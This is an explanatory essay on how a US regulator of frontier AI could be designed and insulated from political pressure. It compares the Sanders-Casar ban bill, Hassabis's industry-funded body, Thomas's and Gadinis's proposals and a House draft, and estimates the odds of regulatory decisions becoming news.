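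A bill introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI that surpasses humans in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also immediately pause work on advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Advanced systems are those trained with at least 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion calculations.

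After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* adds a board of experts, but it would only give advice. A president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will, and could long before the 2026 ruling, so the department would have almost no insulation.

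The AI department would also be famous from its first day, because ending the pause would be its first big decision. No president ever appointed anyone to the Medicare payment board, and the vacancies made little difference, but vacancies in the AI department would keep the industry's most advanced work paused. A president who disliked the pause could instead fill the posts quickly and choose a secretary who would write loose rules.

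During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems or release new ones, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. People could presumably keep using the products they already had, which would avoid the kind of anger that followed the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. But a ban on modifying a system might stop its developer from fixing a fault in it.

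The department's later decisions would draw no less attention. The bill would ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction or changing their own functions. Officials would have to decide when a product people already liked had become deceptive enough to ban. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that the bill had little chance in the Congress where it was introduced. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

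### A regulator that the industry pays for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

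Hassabis's body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and revise its tests perhaps every three months. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted it running before the end of the year. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg soon reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a version under the SEC. But on 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart still described it as an idea. They also report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump privately that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

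Hassabis leaves open who could dismiss the board. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes an answer for the period after the Supreme Court's ruling. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber those from industry by two or three. The president could dismiss the head of the supervising agency, which Thomas would build out of CAISI. Thomas thinks any supervisor will follow the party in power, so the independence has to come from the private board.

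This protection has limits. Courts do not let a private body's rules take effect until the government has approved them, so the supervisor would have to accept or reject each one. The supervisor could also veto new board members, refuse the budget, punish the board for failing to enforce its rules, and write its own rule when the board's was inadequate. A hostile president could use those powers to do a lot of damage without dismissing anyone.

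Thomas's division of the work would help the private regulator avoid attention. The private regulator would examine companies and impose light penalties, such as extra tests for a doubtful model. The supervisor would mostly handle major violations, and might suspend a model already on sale or impose a large fine. The decisions most likely to make the news would therefore fall to a presidential appointee, who would have very little insulation but could at least be blamed at an election. The private regulator would still have to refuse models that failed its tests, and those refusals would be hard to keep quiet.

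### Standards and auditors

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks even this involves the government too much. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he objects that each of the main proposals puts an official whom the president can fire in charge of supervision. By his account, the Treasury's plan gives that role to a Treasury official, while Bloomberg named the SEC, but the president could dismiss either supervisor. Gadinis wants an independent board to write standards for AI companies and outside auditors to check that the companies meet them.

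His model is accounting. In 1973 the accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write international standards, which ran as a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC would not recognise the committee's standards until it changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their jobs at accounting firms. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sat on the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

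Accounting is a good example of quiet regulation, but it may make quiet regulation of AI look easier than it would be. Accounting standards govern how a company reports a loss, whereas an AI standard might bar a company from selling a model because it is too dangerous. If an auditor found that a company had broken that standard, somebody would have to act on the finding, and that person would face the pressure that Gadinis hopes to avoid.

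A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI oversee licensed auditors of AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire these auditors every six months. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would also test models and write voluntary standards, with $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

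| Design | Who could dismiss its leaders | Work likely to stay quiet | Decisions likely to make the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | The president, whatever he had promised | Company reports, inquiries | Emergency orders; licences, if it issued them |
| Sanders and Casar's department | The president | Reviews of development plans | Ending the pause; approving or banning a model |
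| Thomas's industry regulator | Only its own board | Examinations, extra tests | Refusing a model |
| Thomas's supervising agency | The president | Approving rules | Suspending a model on sale; large fines |
| Gadinis's standards board | A foundation, if it copied accounting | Standards, most audits | A failed audit at a famous company |
| CAISI under the House draft | The administration | Voluntary standards, tests | A fine large enough to hurt |

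### The odds of staying out of the news

Some rough arithmetic shows how hard it would be for any of these bodies to stay unnoticed. Assume that a regulator makes 12 important decisions a year and that each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a national story. These numbers are invented, because no AI regulator has a record from which to estimate them. In a four-year presidential term the regulator makes 48 decisions, and the chance that none becomes a national story is

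0.98 × 0.98 × … (48 times) = 0.98^48 ≈ 0.38

or about 38 per cent. Small changes in the assumed chance make a big difference:

| Chance that one decision becomes a story | Chance of no story in four years | Average number of stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 91% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 38% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 9% | 2.4 |

For the regulator to have a 90 per cent chance of a quiet term, no more than about one decision in 450 could become a story. That rate might be realistic for guidance on reporting forms. But if the regulator refused to let a famous company release its newest model, the chance of a story would surely be higher than 5 per cent.

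Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the decisions are *independent*, meaning that whether one becomes a story has no bearing on whether another does. In practice, an accident or an election can make people look harder at everything a regulator does. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the whole term is calm, with a 0.5 per cent chance of a story per decision, and a one-in-four chance that it is tense, with a 6.5 per cent chance per decision. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of no story rises to about 60 per cent, with 79 per cent in a calm term and 4 per cent in a tense one. A regulator could therefore have several quiet years and wrongly conclude that its design had kept it safe.

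Decisions also differ in risk. If 11 of the 12 each year are routine and carry a 0.2 per cent risk, and one concerns a major model and carries a risk of about 22 per cent, the average is again 2 per cent. But the chance of a quiet term falls to about 34 per cent, and nearly all of the risk comes from the four decisions on major models.

One story usually leads to others, since reporters who have covered a regulator once will watch it more closely. This effect begins only after the first story, so it increases the number of stories but not the chance of having at least one. The calculation also leaves out attention unrelated to a regulator's decisions. The Medicare payment board drew such attention without making any decisions, yet this method would have put its chance of staying out of the news at 100 per cent.

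The Federal Reserve shows that an agency can be in the news without being harmed by it. The designer of an AI regulator can therefore try to make news coverage rarer or less dangerous.

### Making decisions less visible, or easier to survive

A law can let experts test a model and let someone else decide how to respond. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a step in this direction with U.S. Congress' *S. 2938* (2025), which would create a programme in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent framework and would then update it every year.

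Separating testing from decision-making protects the testers only if the decision-maker has a real choice. Otherwise, companies will attack the test as if it were the decision. Testers would be safer if politicians sometimes departed from their findings and explained why, because the public could then see who had decided.

Congress can also write the difficult numbers into the law, so that critics have to blame Congress for them. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (Jamison, 2026) recommends clearer statutes, and rules that nobody can change for a fixed period, as partial substitutes for protection from dismissal. The AI proposals differ widely in how much they would write into law. The House draft fixes the revenue threshold and defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in specified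 ways. The Sanders and Casar bill starts with a threshold of 10^25 operations but lets the secretary change it every year. Thomas prefers 10^26, which only a handful of models now exceed, and would leave changes to the supervisor. Hassabis would let the regulator choose the benchmarks.

A computing threshold fixed in statute becomes outdated, because computing power measures how much training a model had and not what it can do. Developers could learn to build a dangerous model with less computation, and the regulator would have no authority over it. If the regulator could change the threshold, it would have to decide each year which companies to cover, and those companies would lobby hard. Even with a fixed threshold and the House draft's precise definition of catastrophe, somebody has to judge how likely the catastrophe is.

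A regulator could also attract less attention, at least per ruling, by making many small rulings. Gadinis describes a review process inside Microsoft that has handled more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, including 450 in the past year. Reviewers work from precedent and pass the hardest cases up to the chief executive. The process once led Microsoft to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. A public regulator that worked like this would have experienced staff and a long record by the time a difficult case arrived, and companies would know roughly what to expect.

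Making more rulings does not by itself reduce the risk of a story. A regulator that made 450 rulings a year would need each to have only about a 0.05 per cent chance of causing a story to match the overall risk of one that made 12 rulings with a 2 per cent chance each. Splitting a big decision into small ones would help even less if opponents noticed that the small ones together permitted a new model.

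A package vote, like the one used for military base closures, might suit an AI regulator's rules, though not its rulings on individual models. The regulator could put its yearly changes to thresholds and required tests into one list that Congress could reject only as a whole. But while most of the country could ignore a round of base closures, every list would affect the same few AI companies, which could spend the year between lists preparing for the next one.

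Giving an elected leader the right to override a regulator could help the regulator survive. British ministers had no such right over the Sentencing Council in 2025, and the government ended up taking a permanent veto. An American president can already get his way at most agencies by dismissing their leaders, but that affects every future decision as well as the one he dislikes. If he could reverse a single ruling, provided he published his reasons, he would have less need to dismiss anyone, and voters would know whom to hold responsible. The regulator's own finding would stay on the record.

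An easy override could become a habit. It would be harder to use if it required published reasons, as in Britain, had a short time limit or needed a confirming vote in the legislature. Thomas includes similar limits. His supervisor would have to give reasons for changing a rule, stay within the regulator's subject and defend the change in court if challenged. An override right would also have to cover export controls, or a president could use them to get around it.

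### Two objections to a quiet regulator

Several of these devices aim to keep most decisions out of the news, and critics object to that aim for two main reasons. One is that developers could more easily influence a regulator that gets little public attention. This is Culpepper's point about quiet politics, and the AI industry has the advantages he described, including expertise that officials lack. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, and he would let companies lend staff to the committees that draft the rules.

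A recent example supports the objection. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill, shared privately with lawmakers by Anthropic, that would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It also set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would use the power. After the draft leaked and many people in the AI safety community complained, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. The attention changed the company's position, which private discussion had apparently not done.

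Thomas replies that a regulator can be built to resist its members. Besides an independent majority on the board, he proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could threaten the budget. Rival companies would also want the rules enforced against each other, because each rule costs some of them more than others. If the private regulator did too little, the supervisor could step in. The private regulator could also publish its tests and reasons, though few people would want to read them.

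This reply is convincing where the companies disagree with one another, but weaker where they all want the same thing, such as a lenient test or a threshold that keeps out new competitors. FINRA's record is not very reassuring either. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found "little evidence" that FINRA has policed brokers adequately, even with SEC oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart also point out that FINRA enforces nearly a century of securities law, while Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. They would prefer that Congress create an expert agency.

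The other objection is that decisions affecting everyone's future should be made democratically. Critics say nobody should decide out of public view whether to release a system that might help somebody build a biological weapon, or whether to slow down a whole industry. Sanders made a version of this argument when he said that a handful of technology executives should not write their own rules. The objection applies especially to Hassabis's proposal, because a body funded mostly by AI companies could coordinate a slowdown among them. Even people who wanted the slowdown might ask who had chosen that body to decide.

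Defenders of delegation can answer that legislators would make the important choice in public when they passed the law, and leave the regulator to apply it. Elected leaders could still override a ruling. Close public attention also doesn't always lead to careful decisions. The row over the Sentencing Council, for example, gained momentum from a false claim. Voters may reasonably want somebody else to read the test results, just as they let inspectors check aircraft.

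That answer works for test methods, reporting rules and most approvals of minor changes. It does not work well for a slowdown or a refusal to release a major model, because legislators cannot specify in advance how much danger is worth accepting for how much benefit. Those decisions involve winners and losers as well as facts, so there is a strong case for making them openly and holding an elected official publicly responsible for them. A private board would then have to pass some of its most important cases to a politician, and would be insulated only for the rest.

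Congress could also give the whole arrangement an expiry date. The audit and transparency rules in the House draft would expire after three years, and the Hawley and Blumenthal programme after seven, unless Congress renewed them. This gives voters and legislators a regular chance to object, but it also means that a regulator's opponents would only have to block a renewal, as President Jackson did with the Second Bank of the United States.
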